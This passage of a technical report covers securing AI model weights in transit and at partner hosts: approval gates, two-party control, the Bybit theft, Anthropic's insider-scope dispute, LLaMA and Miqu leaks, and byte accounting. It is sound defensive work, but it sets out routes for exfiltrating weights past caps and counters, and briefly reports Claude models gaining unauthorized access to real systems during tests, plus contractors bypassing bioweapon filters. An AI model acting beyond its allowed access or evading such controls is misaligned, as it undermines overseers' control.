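| The receiving site has weaker security than the enclave | Attestation and key release keep the weights from the site's ordinary software and administrators. | A flaw in the TEE or a sophisticated physical attack can expose the weights. The site's egress limit can slow their removal. |
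| An exemption is wider than its purpose | The path and account rules limit it to one address and one account. | Any other address that the site may contact is a possible way out. |
| A copy remains in staging or backup | The copy is unreadable without the key, and the developer can destroy the key when it is no longer needed. | Until then, a compromised machine that can still get the key may decrypt the copy. |

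## Approving each transfer

Pinned destinations limit where the weights can go, but not how often they go there. Suppose a thief can already reach inference site 1. If the thief takes over the release service's account and orders another copy of the model for that site, the address, storage account, machine and key will all pass their checks. The developer therefore also needs an approval gate, which checks that somebody authorized this particular delivery before the transfer starts.

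### From request to expiry

The approver bases the decision on a transfer manifest, a signed record of what the developer intends to send, its hash and size, and where and when it will be sent. For one delivery in the example, the manifest might contain these entries.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and hash of the unencrypted weights |
| File | Hash of the encrypted file |
| Size | 2 TB, given to the exact byte |
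| Destination | Site 1's storage account and model store |
| Sender | Release service's account |
| Window | Ten minutes, from 14:00 on a named day |
| Uses | One |
| Reason and requester | Monthly release, requested by a named engineer |

The delivery then goes through six steps.

1. The engineer requests the delivery. Software in the enclave encrypts the weights and fills in the manifest, so nobody types an address or a hash by hand.
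2. An automatic check compares the manifest with the pinned destinations and with the list of models that have passed their release tests. It rejects a mismatch before any person sees the request.
3. A second authorized person reads the manifest and signs it with a physical security key.
4. The gate issues a permission that works once, for that file, destination, size and window.
5. The transfer service verifies the permission, opens the route and sends the file.
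6. The receiving site confirms that the right file has arrived, and the transfer service cancels the permission and closes the route. If the window ends first, the route closes anyway.

A permission with only some of these limits would leave gaps. The delivery takes 160 seconds at 100 gigabits a second, so a ten-minute window allows for a slow start. But the link could carry 7.5 TB in that time, almost four copies of the weights, so the transfer service also has to count bytes and stop at the stated size. The hash prevents someone from substituting another file of the same size, such as an unreleased model.

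If the manifest lists a single hash of the whole file, the transfer service can't finish checking the file until it has read all 2 TB. If the service sends the file as it reads it, a wrong file will already have left by then. The manifest can instead list a hash for each 1 GB block, so the service can stop at the first block that doesn't match. This adds 2,000 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 64 kilobytes.

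The approver cannot tell from an encrypted file's hash which model is inside, so the machine that encrypts the weights has to sign a statement linking the encrypted file to the unencrypted one. If each of the ten sites has its own key, encrypting one model produces ten different files, and a release needs ten manifests, which one person can approve together. With ten windows of ten minutes, the exempt links are open for at most 100 minutes a month, compared with 43,200 if the developer never closes them.

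A thief who has taken over the transfer service can make it ignore the permission. The firewall at the enclave boundary should therefore keep the route closed until it has verified the permission itself. It should also keep its own count of bytes, which the developer can later compare with the manifests.

### Approving a person's access is weaker

Anthropic's 2025 two-party control authorizes a person to use the weights. It requires a security key, a stated reason, a time limit, and a second person's agreement at the time of the request. The last requirement seems to rule out blanket approvals given weeks ahead.

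Approving access is a poor fit for bulk transfers, though it makes sense for an engineer who is tracing a fault and cannot say in advance which files they will need. In the example, an hour's access to an exempt link would let an engineer send up to 45 TB, or 22 copies of the model. The second person would have approved the engineer's reason, but the engineer, or a thief using the engineer's laptop, would choose the files, the number of copies and any destination the account could reach. Approving a single transfer instead allows only one copy to go to one place.

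Anthropic's wording covers "any employee" who needs access to the weights. It is unclear how the rule applies to a backup scheduler or a release service, which reads the weights with no employee present. Anthropic may require two people to approve each change to such a job, or it may treat the jobs separately. A reviewer would have to ask Anthropic which it does, because most transfers in the example run unattended.

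The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues supplements a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and covers two-party control under entry AC-3(2). NIST's text requires two authorized people to approve whichever privileged actions an organization selects. The draft says developers should emphasise operations on protected models and their keys, and it requires at least one custodian to take part in authorizing any operation on weights.

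Custodians have the highest of the draft's five sensitivity levels for staff. They complete a background disclosure modelled on the US government's security clearance form. The developer interviews them and their referees, and rescreens them every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues still want a second person because a private company's vetting may miss a sophisticated adversary. NIST also suggests rotating the approvers so that two have less opportunity to collude.

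The draft allows two ways to enforce the rule. In a multi-party workflow, software waits for both approvals, but an administrator of the software may be able to override it. With split knowledge, each person holds part of a cryptographic key and neither part works alone, so an administrator has nothing to override. However, the developer has to plan for someone losing their part or leaving.

AC-3(2) doesn't define an "operation" on weights. If each automatic update during reinforcement learning counts as one, a custodian would have to approve several a day, which would make careful review unlikely.

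### How many decisions to give people

The example inventory implies about 2,715 transfers a year. A developer could have people approve every transfer, or have them approve only each release and each change of destination and leave routine transfers to automatic checks. The table is based on the second approach and on the assumption that people renew the permission for each automated route monthly.

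| Transfers | Number a year | What people approve | Decisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases to ten sites and the partner | 144 | Each release | 12 |
| Replication to a second training site | 12 | Each transfer | 12 |
| Restoration tests | 4 | Each test | 4 |
| Daily backups | 365 | The route, monthly | 12 |
| Reinforcement learning updates | 2,190 | The route, monthly | 12 |
| Total | 2,715 | | 52 |

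Changes of destination would add a few more decisions. Approvers would then make about one decision a week instead of seven a day. If they had to approve each training step individually, 65 steps a day would require about 24,000 decisions a year.

Research on a different kind of approval suggests that people would handle seven approvals a day badly. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of permission requests, though that alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe.

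Hyrax, a software company, reports on its blog that Anthropic's human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) in a test, while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic published the results to support making automatic review the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. Approving a command on one's own computer is also very different from approving the export of a company's most valuable file. The absolute rates may not carry over to weight transfers, but the decline with repetition probably does. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting a task, and infers that people read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. Users may instead reject many plans as a matter of taste.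 Still, the comparison gives some support for asking people to approve a release as a whole rather than each file.

Adding approvers helps less than keeping them attentive. If each approver has a chance *q* of noticing a bad request, and they judge independently, then with *n* approvers:

chance that at least one notices = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| One approver's chance of noticing | With two approvers | With three approvers |
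|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 17% | 31% | 43% |
| 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

Three people at the testers' early rate would miss more than half of the bad requests, but one careful person with a readable manifest and few requests to review could do much better.

### Transfers that nobody can review

Backups and reinforcement learning updates need a standing permission, which authorizes a series of similar transfers within fixed limits. Two people approve the limits, and software checks each transfer against them. For the reinforcement learning route, the permission could allow eight updates a day of up to 40 GB each and a 2 TB snapshot once every 25 steps, all to one pinned site. It would expire after a month or when the training run ended, whichever came first.

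The limits need some slack because updates vary in size. In the example, six updates of 32 GB come to 192 GB a day, while the permission allows 320 GB. A thief who controlled the trainer could use the remaining 128 GB a day and would need about 16 days to send a full copy. This is almost as much protection as the enclave's own cap of 100 GB a day provides. Without a separate limit on snapshots, the thief could send the whole copy at once.

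Hashes are less useful here than in a monthly release. Nobody can approve the hash of an update in advance, because the file doesn't exist until the trainer finishes the step. The trainer's software has to write the manifest, so the hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since then. A thief who controls the trainer can produce a valid manifest for any file that fits the limits.

A person should review every outgoing transfer of weights that the software rejects, since there should be few, and a sample of those it accepts. Thiergart and colleagues propose a similar division of work for data entering a protected network, in which automatic tools quarantine suspicious files and people review either all of them or a sample large enough to tell whether the tools are working.

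### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the Dubai-based exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to the North Korean state. Bybit already had a form of two-party control, which required at least three people to sign any transfer out of the wallet that held the money. The signers all approved the transfer because the thieves had changed the description of what they were signing.

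On the night of the US$1.5 billion hack, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, logged on to approve what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts. He was the last to sign, according to the security company CertiK, and the web page he saw showed the correct address. Thirty minutes later the chief financial officer called to tell him about the hack, as The Star's *A US$1.5bil hack* (2025) recounts.

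The signers had used a web page from an outside supplier, Safe. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the thieves altered the page's code so that it displayed the intended transfer but sent a different request for signature. Signing it gave the thieves control of the software that governed the wallet. They then emptied the wallet of its assets, including 401,347 ether.

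Sygnia, a security company that investigated the theft, found the altered code on every machine that had started or signed the transaction. When it issued its interim report, described in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), it had found no break-in to Bybit's own systems. The code became active only for Bybit's wallet and one other address, probably the thieves' own. Two minutes after the theft, the thieves replaced the altered files with clean ones.

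Each signer approved the request on a hardware wallet, a small separate device that holds a signing key. This gave them a second place to check the request. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Andrew Fierman of the analysis company Chainalysis says they signed without verifying the full details there. Zhou admitted that he hadn't checked everything, but American Banker also quotes him complaining that such a transfer "doesn't exactly show the destination; it shows a lot of code".

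Rivas and colleagues point out that an ordinary person could not read the underlying data, and that Bybit had legitimately signed a similar-looking operation in January. Even a careful signer who noticed the unusual type of request might have remembered the earlier one and approved it.

Bybit also had software that looked for suspicious withdrawals. Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point told Communications of the ACM that transactions can look normal to such systems when a thief has gained access by deception. The same could happen with weights if an approver's screen showed "site 1" while the permission was for a bucket in someone else's account. Over the example's exempt link, the transfer would finish about 27 minutes before a call like the one Zhou received.

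The formula for several approvers assumes that they judge independently, so it doesn't apply to a case like Bybit's, where the signers all relied on the same supplier's page. Ten more signers using that page would have seen the same false description.

### Making an approval mean what it appears to mean

The most direct remedy is to display the request on a device that the gate's software cannot alter. The device should build its display from the exact data that the approver will sign. Rivas and colleagues recommend hardware wallets that can do this for certain messages, even if a thief fully controls the signer's laptop. Current message formats still cannot make every complex cryptocurrency operation readable, but a transfer manifest is much simpler. It has about ten fields, and the device could display "inference site 1, 2 TB, one use" in plain words. The developer would have to buy and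 maintain these devices, and a different team or supplier should write their software than the one that writes the gate's.

An automatic check immediately before the transfer would catch some false requests that people approve. Rivas and colleagues think an internal service that compared transactions with set policies might have prevented the Bybit theft. In the example, the firewall would check the signed manifest against its own copy of the list of pinned destinations, and no number of signatures could override a mismatch. When a legitimate destination changes, the delivery has to wait until someone updates the list.

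The developer should also limit what an approval can do. Bybit's signers thought they were moving money, but the same kind of signature could also replace the wallet's controlling software. Rivas and colleagues argue that a simpler wallet, limited to the transfers Bybit needed, would have avoided this. For weights, a signature on a manifest should authorize only a delivery. Changing a pinned destination or the gate's software should require a different form, different keys and preferably different people.

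A permission also needs to name who may use it. The Bybit thieves submitted the signed transaction themselves, which worked because the wallet accepted valid signatures from any sender. If the gate ties each permission to the release service's account and machine, a thief who copies the permission cannot use it elsewhere.

Finally, the developer can add a delay between approval and delivery. During an hour's wait, the gate could use separate software to send the manifest to the receiving site and to a security officer who took no part in the approval. Either could stop a delivery they didn't recognise. An hour's delay would work for a monthly release but not for reinforcement learning at 65 steps a day, where a new update is due about every 22 minutes.

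None of these measures stops approvers from approving out of habit. The developer can check whether they are reading the manifests by occasionally submitting a false one that the transfer service will never carry out. One a month would add 12 decisions a year to the 52 in the table. Twelve tests are too few to measure precisely how often approvers catch a false manifest, but enough to identify someone who approves everything.

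### Who can change the gate

The Bybit thieves got past at least three signers by compromising one software developer. CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack* reports that the thieves used active login tokens, which let them avoid the extra identity checks at login. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* adds that they timed their activity to match the developer's normal working hours. A morning login is therefore weak evidence of who is making a change in the afternoon. Maintainers of an approval gate should have to use a physical key for each change, just as approvers do for each manifest.

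Another entry in NIST's catalogue, reproduced in Cloudaware's *CM-5(4) Access Restrictions for Change*, requires two people to authorize changes to whichever system components an organization selects. The Secure Controls Framework, which maps security standards onto one another, links a NIST requirement for dual authorization with a two-person rule for changes to sensitive systems. A developer could apply such a rule to the gate, the pinned list and the software on the approvers' devices.

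Anthropic's 2025 controls require additional reviews of some changes to the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, cryptographic signatures on all changes to them, and a named team responsible for critical parts. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. A change to an approval gate should never count as routine, since a single altered line could make the gate accept any manifest.

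The people who approve transfers shouldn't also maintain the gate. A maintainer who can approve transfers could change the gate's software and then sign a request that exploits the change. Someone who edits the pinned list shouldn't approve deliveries either, or one person could add a destination and help send weights to it. In a large company, separating these roles mainly takes staff time. A small developer may not have enough people to fill every role. The engineers who request releases could then also propose changes to the pinned list, as long as others approve both.

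Approvers need access only to the manifest, not to the weights, so the developer can choose them from outside the teams that handle the model. They also don't have to count towards RAND's suggested maximum of 20 people who can copy the weights.

### Emergencies

A transfer that needs two approvers can stall when one is asleep or on a plane. Tenable's *AC 3(2)* reproduces what appears to be an older version of NIST's text, under which organizations do not require dual authorization when an immediate response is necessary for public or environmental safety. Under the version that Thiergart and colleagues quote, organizations need only consider the risk of requiring it in those situations. Neither version includes an exception for a company whose chatbot is offline.

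Few emergencies require a new copy of the weights to leave the enclave. If a release has problems, a site that kept the previous version can switch back without a transfer. If a site's model store fails, the other nine can serve some of its customers while the developer finds an approver. The most urgent case is probably the loss of the training enclave, when the developer must restore a 14 TB checkpoint from the backup site. Even then, repairing or replacing the machines is likely to take longer than finding two people to approve the transfer.

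The developer can make delays less likely by having more custodians on call. Suppose that each is unreachable 20% of the time, independently of the others, and that a transfer needs approval from two. With only two custodians, the developer couldn't approve a transfer 36% of the time. With three, this falls to about 10%, and with five, to 0.7%. But five people form ten pairs, so a thief looking for two who would collude has more options.

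Two people could also approve emergency deliveries in advance. After each release, they would sign a permission to send the current model once more to each site, using the same pinned destination and hash. If a site lost its copy, one person on call could activate the permission, and the gate would immediately alert the security team. The permission would expire at the next release. A thief who activated it could send one extra copy of a known file to an approved site, which is far less dangerous than the broad "break glass" access that RAND's experts described.

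Emergency access should have the same limits on file, destination and size as ordinary access. If an outage lifted those limits, a thief who knew this would have a reason to cause one and might be able to. The day after any emergency transfer, people who weren't involved should review it and replace the permission it used.

One person should be enough to stop a transfer, since a mistaken stop just delays a delivery. Every approver, the receiving site and the security team should be able to close a route without asking anyone. Reopening it should take two people, because a transfer started by mistake can mean losing control of the model weights.

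## Weights hosted by cloud providers, customers and other partners

In the example, the developer's controls on a partner delivery end at the partner's storage account. Once the 2 TB file arrives, the partner decides who can log in to the servers and what data may leave its network, and its backup software may copy the disks overnight. The partner may have no egress limit of its own. The developer can still use its contract and any decryption keys it has kept, but it sees far less of what happens to the weights than it does in its own enclave.

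### Four kinds of host

A cloud provider sells its own customers access to the model and may keep copies in several regions to meet demand. When the developer rents a data centre, it runs its own software and customers still connect to it directly, but the landlord's staff control the building and often repair the machines. Some customers want the model on their own premises, where they might keep it for years without special expertise in protecting weights. Evaluators and governments sometimes want the weights for tests that ordinary access doesn't allow, or for use on a closed network.

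| Host | Who usually runs the software that loads the weights | Who can touch the machines | What the developer can normally see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | The provider, or both companies together | The provider's technicians | Its own deliveries, and whatever records the contract entitles it to |
| Rented data centre | The developer | The landlord's technicians | Its own software's logs, but not who enters the room |
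| Customer's premises | The customer | The customer's staff and contractors | Very little, if the machines are offline |
| Evaluator or government | The recipient | The recipient's staff | Often nothing, if the network is classified |

A cloud provider is likely to have better security staff than a bank or a small evaluator, but it also has many more employees and sites. Even an ordinary 1-gigabit connection at a customer's office could send out the example's 2 TB model in about four and a half hours.

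The developer should first ask whether the partner needs the weights. An evaluator can instead query the model over the internet, or send code to the enclave as a research team would. A government that wants to run the model on a classified network does need the weights, because the network cannot connect to the developer's servers.

### Which models are hosted where

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains an inventory of the company's models and the places where it serves them. It dates from February 2026.

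| Model | Where Anthropic serves it |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex, Microsoft's Azure, and directly |
| Older commercial models | The same four |
| Claude Gov, a version for national security work | AWS Secret Cloud and AWS Top Secret Cloud |
| Other fine-tuned models | Bedrock, and directly |
| Internal models | Only inside Anthropic |

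In February, the most capable model Anthropic sold was available through three outside companies, all of which also develop AI models. The inventory predates Mythos Preview, a more capable model, so it does not show where Anthropic's newest weights are in late 2026. A reviewer should ask any developer for a current list.

Even a current list of platforms would not show which buildings hold copies of the weights. A provider can accept a request in one region and process it in another, so the number of regions offering a model only roughly indicates how many sites hold its weights. The word "directly" is also ambiguous, because a developer can run its own service on rented machines. In its 2025 report, Anthropic included attacks on cloud infrastructure providers among the supply-chain threats it had considered.

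A developer may see little of what happens at a government site, as with Anthropic's Claude Gov. Users need at least a Secret clearance and must work from accredited networks. The model refuses fewer national security requests than the commercial versions do, and Anthropic reported that it did not monitor the model's use. The classified cloud may protect the weights better than a commercial one would, but Anthropic has to rely on the provider and the government to notice problems.

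### What a developer can require

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for the set of protections it introduced in May 2025. Anthropic says its partners must have security controls equivalent to its own, and lists nine controls. The table adds what each control could mean for weights and how a developer might check it.

| Required control | What it could mean for weights | How a developer could check |
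|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | A stolen password alone doesn't open the serving systems | Inspect the login settings |
| Multi-party code review | One engineer cannot alter the software that handles weights | Examine a sample of changes |
| Role-based access | Only staff whose jobs require it can reach the systems | Compare the access list with the staff list |
| Integrity verification | Altered files or software don't run | Check hashes and attestation directly |
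| Logical separation | Software keeps other customers away from the weights | Commission an attempt to cross the boundary |
| Insider threat protections | The partner screens and monitors its own staff | Read the policy and an auditor's findings |
| Audit logging | The partner records who used the systems | Receive a copy of the log as events occur |
| Penetration testing | Hired testers look for ways in | Read the full results, not a summary |
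| Access approval for model deployments | Nobody can start a new deployment without permission | Hold one of the approvals |

Logical separation is weaker than physical separation, because other customers' software may share the provider's machines or network and a flaw could connect them. The list also doesn't mention egress limits, the number of copies or their deletion. Anthropic introduces the nine items with "including", so its contracts may require more. A partner with equivalent controls would need some form of egress limit.

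A developer negotiating its own contract should ask for those missing controls. The partner could agree to keep no more than a set number of copies at named sites, and to add a site only after the developer approves it as a new destination. It could also exclude the weights from its ordinary backups. If the partner rents machines from another company, the same terms should bind that company. The partner should also agree to delete each version it retires, and to destroy the key in case it misses a disk.

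An egress limit is harder to set for a partner with many sites. Suppose the example's partner runs the model on 20 clusters and caps outbound traffic from each at 1 TB a day. A thief who controls one cluster needs two days to remove the 2 TB model, but one who controls all 20 can take a different twentieth of the file from each and finish in 2.4 hours, using a tenth of each cluster's daily allowance. The partner therefore needs to monitor total outbound traffic across all its clusters as well as the traffic from each one.

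### What it can verify

The developer can trust evidence from its own systems most. If the developer holds the decryption keys, its key service can check each machine at the partner's site and keep a record that the partner cannot edit. A log from the partner's systems is weaker evidence, because someone with enough authority there could change what the systems record. Sending each log entry to the developer as soon as it is written prevents later edits, but it doesn't help if the partner never recorded the event.

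Independent audits cover some of what the developer cannot see. An auditor can interview guards, examine a sample of access requests and compare the machines in a room with the partner's inventory. The developer should check that the audit covered the clusters that hold its weights, since a large provider's certificate may cover its general systems but little of a special arrangement for one customer. An audit also covers only a past period, so it cannot show that staff have followed the rules since then.

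A customer's controls inside its cloud account give limited protection against the cloud provider. Anthropic, for example, allows only approved devices that it manages to log in to systems containing weights, and it uses cloud policies to stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its perimeter. These controls help against someone who steals an Anthropic employee's login, but a technician who repairs the provider's servers presumably doesn't need an Anthropic laptop to access them, and the provider runs the system that enforces the policies.

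The developer has some leverage because a partner wants each new model. In the example, the developer can withhold the monthly release from a partner that has failed an audit or refused an inspection. That partner would still have the previous model, so the developer should do its strictest checks before the first delivery.

### The dispute over Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic set itself the standard of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included corporate espionage teams, criminal groups, terrorists and employees. Anthropic excluded states that specifically target it, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that could build new attacks from unknown flaws. It also promised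 to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the standard.

In November 2025, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude, an outside critic publicly argued that Anthropic was probably violating this policy.

1. A developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them.
2. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams and had made no exception for those at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
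3. Claude was available in many cloud regions, so its weights were probably in many of those companies' ordinary data centres.
4. With a senior executive's support, a provider's own team would have almost unlimited physical access to machines running Claude.
5. Anthropic's white paper with Pattern Labs recommended protections that most data centres lacked, so a competent team with that access could probably extract the weights.

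The critic thought such a theft unlikely. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and about a 50% chance that at least one had a capable team. He objected that Anthropic had made a specific promise and wasn't keeping it, which would make the rest of the policy harder to rely on, though he didn't think the company was being especially reckless.

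Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. According to the critic, he later added that a May 2025 change to the policy, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

Anthropic's published version history (2026) records that change. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". From 14 May, the month Anthropic activated ASL-3, it excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning those with access to systems that process model weights. Many people who run a provider's data centres have such access. If they count as insiders, most of the critic's scenario falls outside the commitment.

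A second Anthropic employee initially took that view, saying the scenario was out of scope and citing CISA's definition of insider threats to support a broad reading. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners. He thought the main danger from models of that generation came from individuals and small terrorist groups, so the aim was to stop most opportunistic thieves.

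The critic replied that almost everyone he had asked understood "insiders" to mean people who worked at Anthropic. He estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the commitment, compared with the 50 to 100 he had expected. The staff member said he didn't think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights. He added that people inside Anthropic would outnumber those who did.

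This answer changed the argument, because access to a machine is different from permission to use the weights on it. The staff member said he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to weights, and wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently. He thought partner employees who could reach the machines but had no such authorization were in scope, and his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them. He added that this wasn't his decision and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

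The two agreed that at least some of the provider's staff were in scope but disagreed about whether those staff could succeed. Another participant pointed to AWS's Nitro System, which Amazon designed so that none of its operators can read customers' data. The participant also cited a review by the security company NCC Group that found no gaps in that claim. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such protections.

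Nitro is good evidence that a curious technician could not walk up to a server and copy a model. It is weaker evidence that a project supported by senior executives could not copy one, because the company that builds and maintains a protected system is well placed to alter it.

The critic had the stronger case on the wording. Version 2.2 attaches its definition of insiders to the phrase "internal employees", which is an odd place to exclude the staff of other companies. Whether Anthropic was in breach depends on how well each provider protects the machines, and Anthropic has not published enough for an outsider to judge. The critic's point about the upper limit on security holds for any developer whose host can read the weights. If attestation and key release worked even against the host, the developer could be more secure than the provider's general standards suggest, but current hardware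 doesn't fully achieve that.

### What later versions say

During the exchange, the second staff member said he would press for clearer wording in the next version. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic still did not say whether a partner's employees could be insiders. It still named corporate espionage among the threats it defended against, still excluded sophisticated insiders, and kept almost the same definition of them.

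Anthropic had by then rewritten the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, posted on the day of the change, an Anthropic employee giving his own views predicted that some people would be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". He noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. In its risk report, the company said it had found the earlier lists of required controls "overly rigid".

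Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. The main text has no separate criterion for partners' environments, but it makes the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, responsible for reviewing major contracts such as deployment partnerships. Each year a third party checks whether the company has followed the policy's procedures, but not how well the protections work.

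Version 3.4 also contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends security roughly at RAND's fourth level and protection against insiders as senior as a company's chief executive. But developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, a developer could follow the recommendation and still leave them out of its threat model, the exclusion the critic had objected to.

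### Leaks by people who were allowed to have the weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, which take up about 130 GB at 2 bytes each. Meta had already sent complete copies to people whose computers it didn't control, so nobody needed to break into the company to get the weights.

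The LLaMA leak shows that a recipient's agreement to keep weights private cannot prevent copying. The risk grows with the number of recipients. If each of a hundred recipients independently had a 1% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. The LLaMA leak is weak evidence about how likely a closed frontier model is to leak from a cloud provider, because Meta shared LLaMA widely for research. A provider that sells access to a model has a commercial reason to protect it and can keep most of its employees away from the files.

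In January 2024, a model with 70 billion parameters appeared on Hugging Face under the name Miqu. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. It was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, small enough to fit on a laptop's disk. Even with a cap of 100 GB a day on outbound data, the whole copy could have left the customer's site in less than a day.

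Mensch also said that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify a file's source. A developer could put a different watermark in each partner's copy, so that a leaked file could be traced to the partner responsible. That might deter an employee who expected to get caught, but it cannot retrieve the model, and a thief who ran the weights in private would never reveal the mark.

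The Mistral case is closer to a commercial delivery because the recipient was a customer. One of the customer's employees was able to take a usable copy. However, Mistral had distributed the model fairly freely, and the leaked version was no longer its best. Neither case tested a system in which the developer kept the keys and released them only to approved machines.

Two incidents from 2026 involved outside companies but not the theft of weights. In one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. The route stayed open for several weeks, until Anthropic received an outside tip in April. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. That response would be too slow for a partner's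 weight store, because a 10-gigabit-per-second link could carry three copies of the example model in 90 minutes.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the other incident, in which a third party misconfigured its evaluation environment and gave Claude models access to the internet. As a result, the models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. If an evaluator held the weights in an environment with the same fault, a thief could use the connection to send them out. Before delivering weights to an evaluator, a developer should try to reach the internet from the machine that will hold them.

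## Accounting for every byte and testing the arrangement

To learn what actually left the enclave, the developer has to measure the traffic and compare it with the signed manifests. In the example, the manifests for one release to ten sites total 20 TB, so exactly 20 TB should leave the enclave, 2 TB should arrive at each site, and the exempt links should carry nothing at any other time.

### Comparing manifests with traffic

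Each delivery needs at least two counters, one at the enclave boundary and one at the receiving site. Different teams should run them under different administrator accounts, and both counters should report to a third system that compares the counts. If the transfer service supplied both figures, a thief who controlled it could make them agree. The enclave's counter can use an optical splitter, which diverts part of the light in a fibre to a separate device. The transfer service has no connection to that device and cannot alter its readings.

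Ordinary network meters may not be able to account for every byte. Some keep byte counts as 32-bit numbers, which return to zero after about 4.3 GB. At 100 gigabits a second that happens about three times a second, so readings taken once a minute would not show how much data had passed. A 64-bit counter would take 47 years to return to zero at that speed.

| What the records show | Innocent explanation | What else it could mean |
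|---|---|---|
| More data left the enclave than the manifest allows | The software sent part of the file twice | Someone added data to the delivery |
| Less data arrived than left | The connection failed partway | Some of the traffic went elsewhere |
| More data arrived than left | The site fetched a missing piece from another site | An unrecorded route reaches the site |
| Traffic has no manifest | Staff have not yet written up an emergency delivery | Someone made an unauthorized transfer |
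| A manifest has no traffic | Staff cancelled the delivery | The file left by another route, or someone is saving the permission for later |

The comparison has to cover each delivery separately, because a monthly total can hide a diverted delivery. If one site misses a 2 TB release, a thief could send 2 TB somewhere else and the month's total would still match the expected figure.

The approval gate should already have stopped any delivery that exceeds its stated size, so the comparison mainly catches failures of the gate. The comparison happens too late to prevent a theft that takes 160 seconds. The developer can limit the damage by withholding new permission for a route until the byte counts for the previous delivery match.

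Each link should carry zero bytes outside its approved windows. It is open for only ten minutes a month, and any traffic at other times is a fault or an attack. This check needs no judgement, but the developer has to move routine status messages to the capped network, or they will set off the alarm and staff will learn to ignore it.

### Why the count has to be exact

A network meter's reading never matches the size of the file sent, because the meter also counts packet headers. Packets are often 1,500 bytes, and about 40 of those bytes hold addresses and other control information. These headers add about 2.7% to the traffic, or 55 GB for a 2 TB file. Allowing a 3% difference would stop the false alarms they cause.

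But 3% of a 20 TB release is 600 GB, which is 30% of the 2 TB model. Four releases could hide a full copy. In general, if each release sends one copy to every site:

releases needed to hide a copy = 1 ÷ (tolerance × number of sites), rounded up

The model's size cancels out, so a larger model gives no protection here. More sites make the problem worse. With 100 sites, a 3% tolerance would hide three full copies in a single release. Even with ten sites, one release could hide the 500 GB 4-bit version of the model.

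| Tolerance | Hidden in one 20 TB release | Monthly releases to hide 2 TB | Hidden in one 14 TB backup | Daily backups to hide 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 600 GB | 4 | 420 GB | 5 |
| 1% | 200 GB | 10 | 140 GB | 15 |
| 0.1% | 20 GB | 100 | 14 GB | 143 |

Backups are the more urgent case because they run every day. With a 3% tolerance, a thief could hide a copy in five days of backups, compared with 20 days under the enclave's cap. The tolerance would have to drop to about 0.7% for theft through backups to take as long as theft through the capped routes.

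The developer needs no tolerance if it counts the file and the overheads separately. One way is to put a gateway at the enclave boundary that ends the transfer service's connection and opens a new one to the site. The gateway takes in one 1 GB block at a time, checks its hash against the manifest, and sends it on in new packets. The file data it accepts from the enclave must then match the file size in the manifest to the byte. Because the gateway writes the outgoing headers itself, a thief inside the enclave cannot hide anything in those 55 GB.

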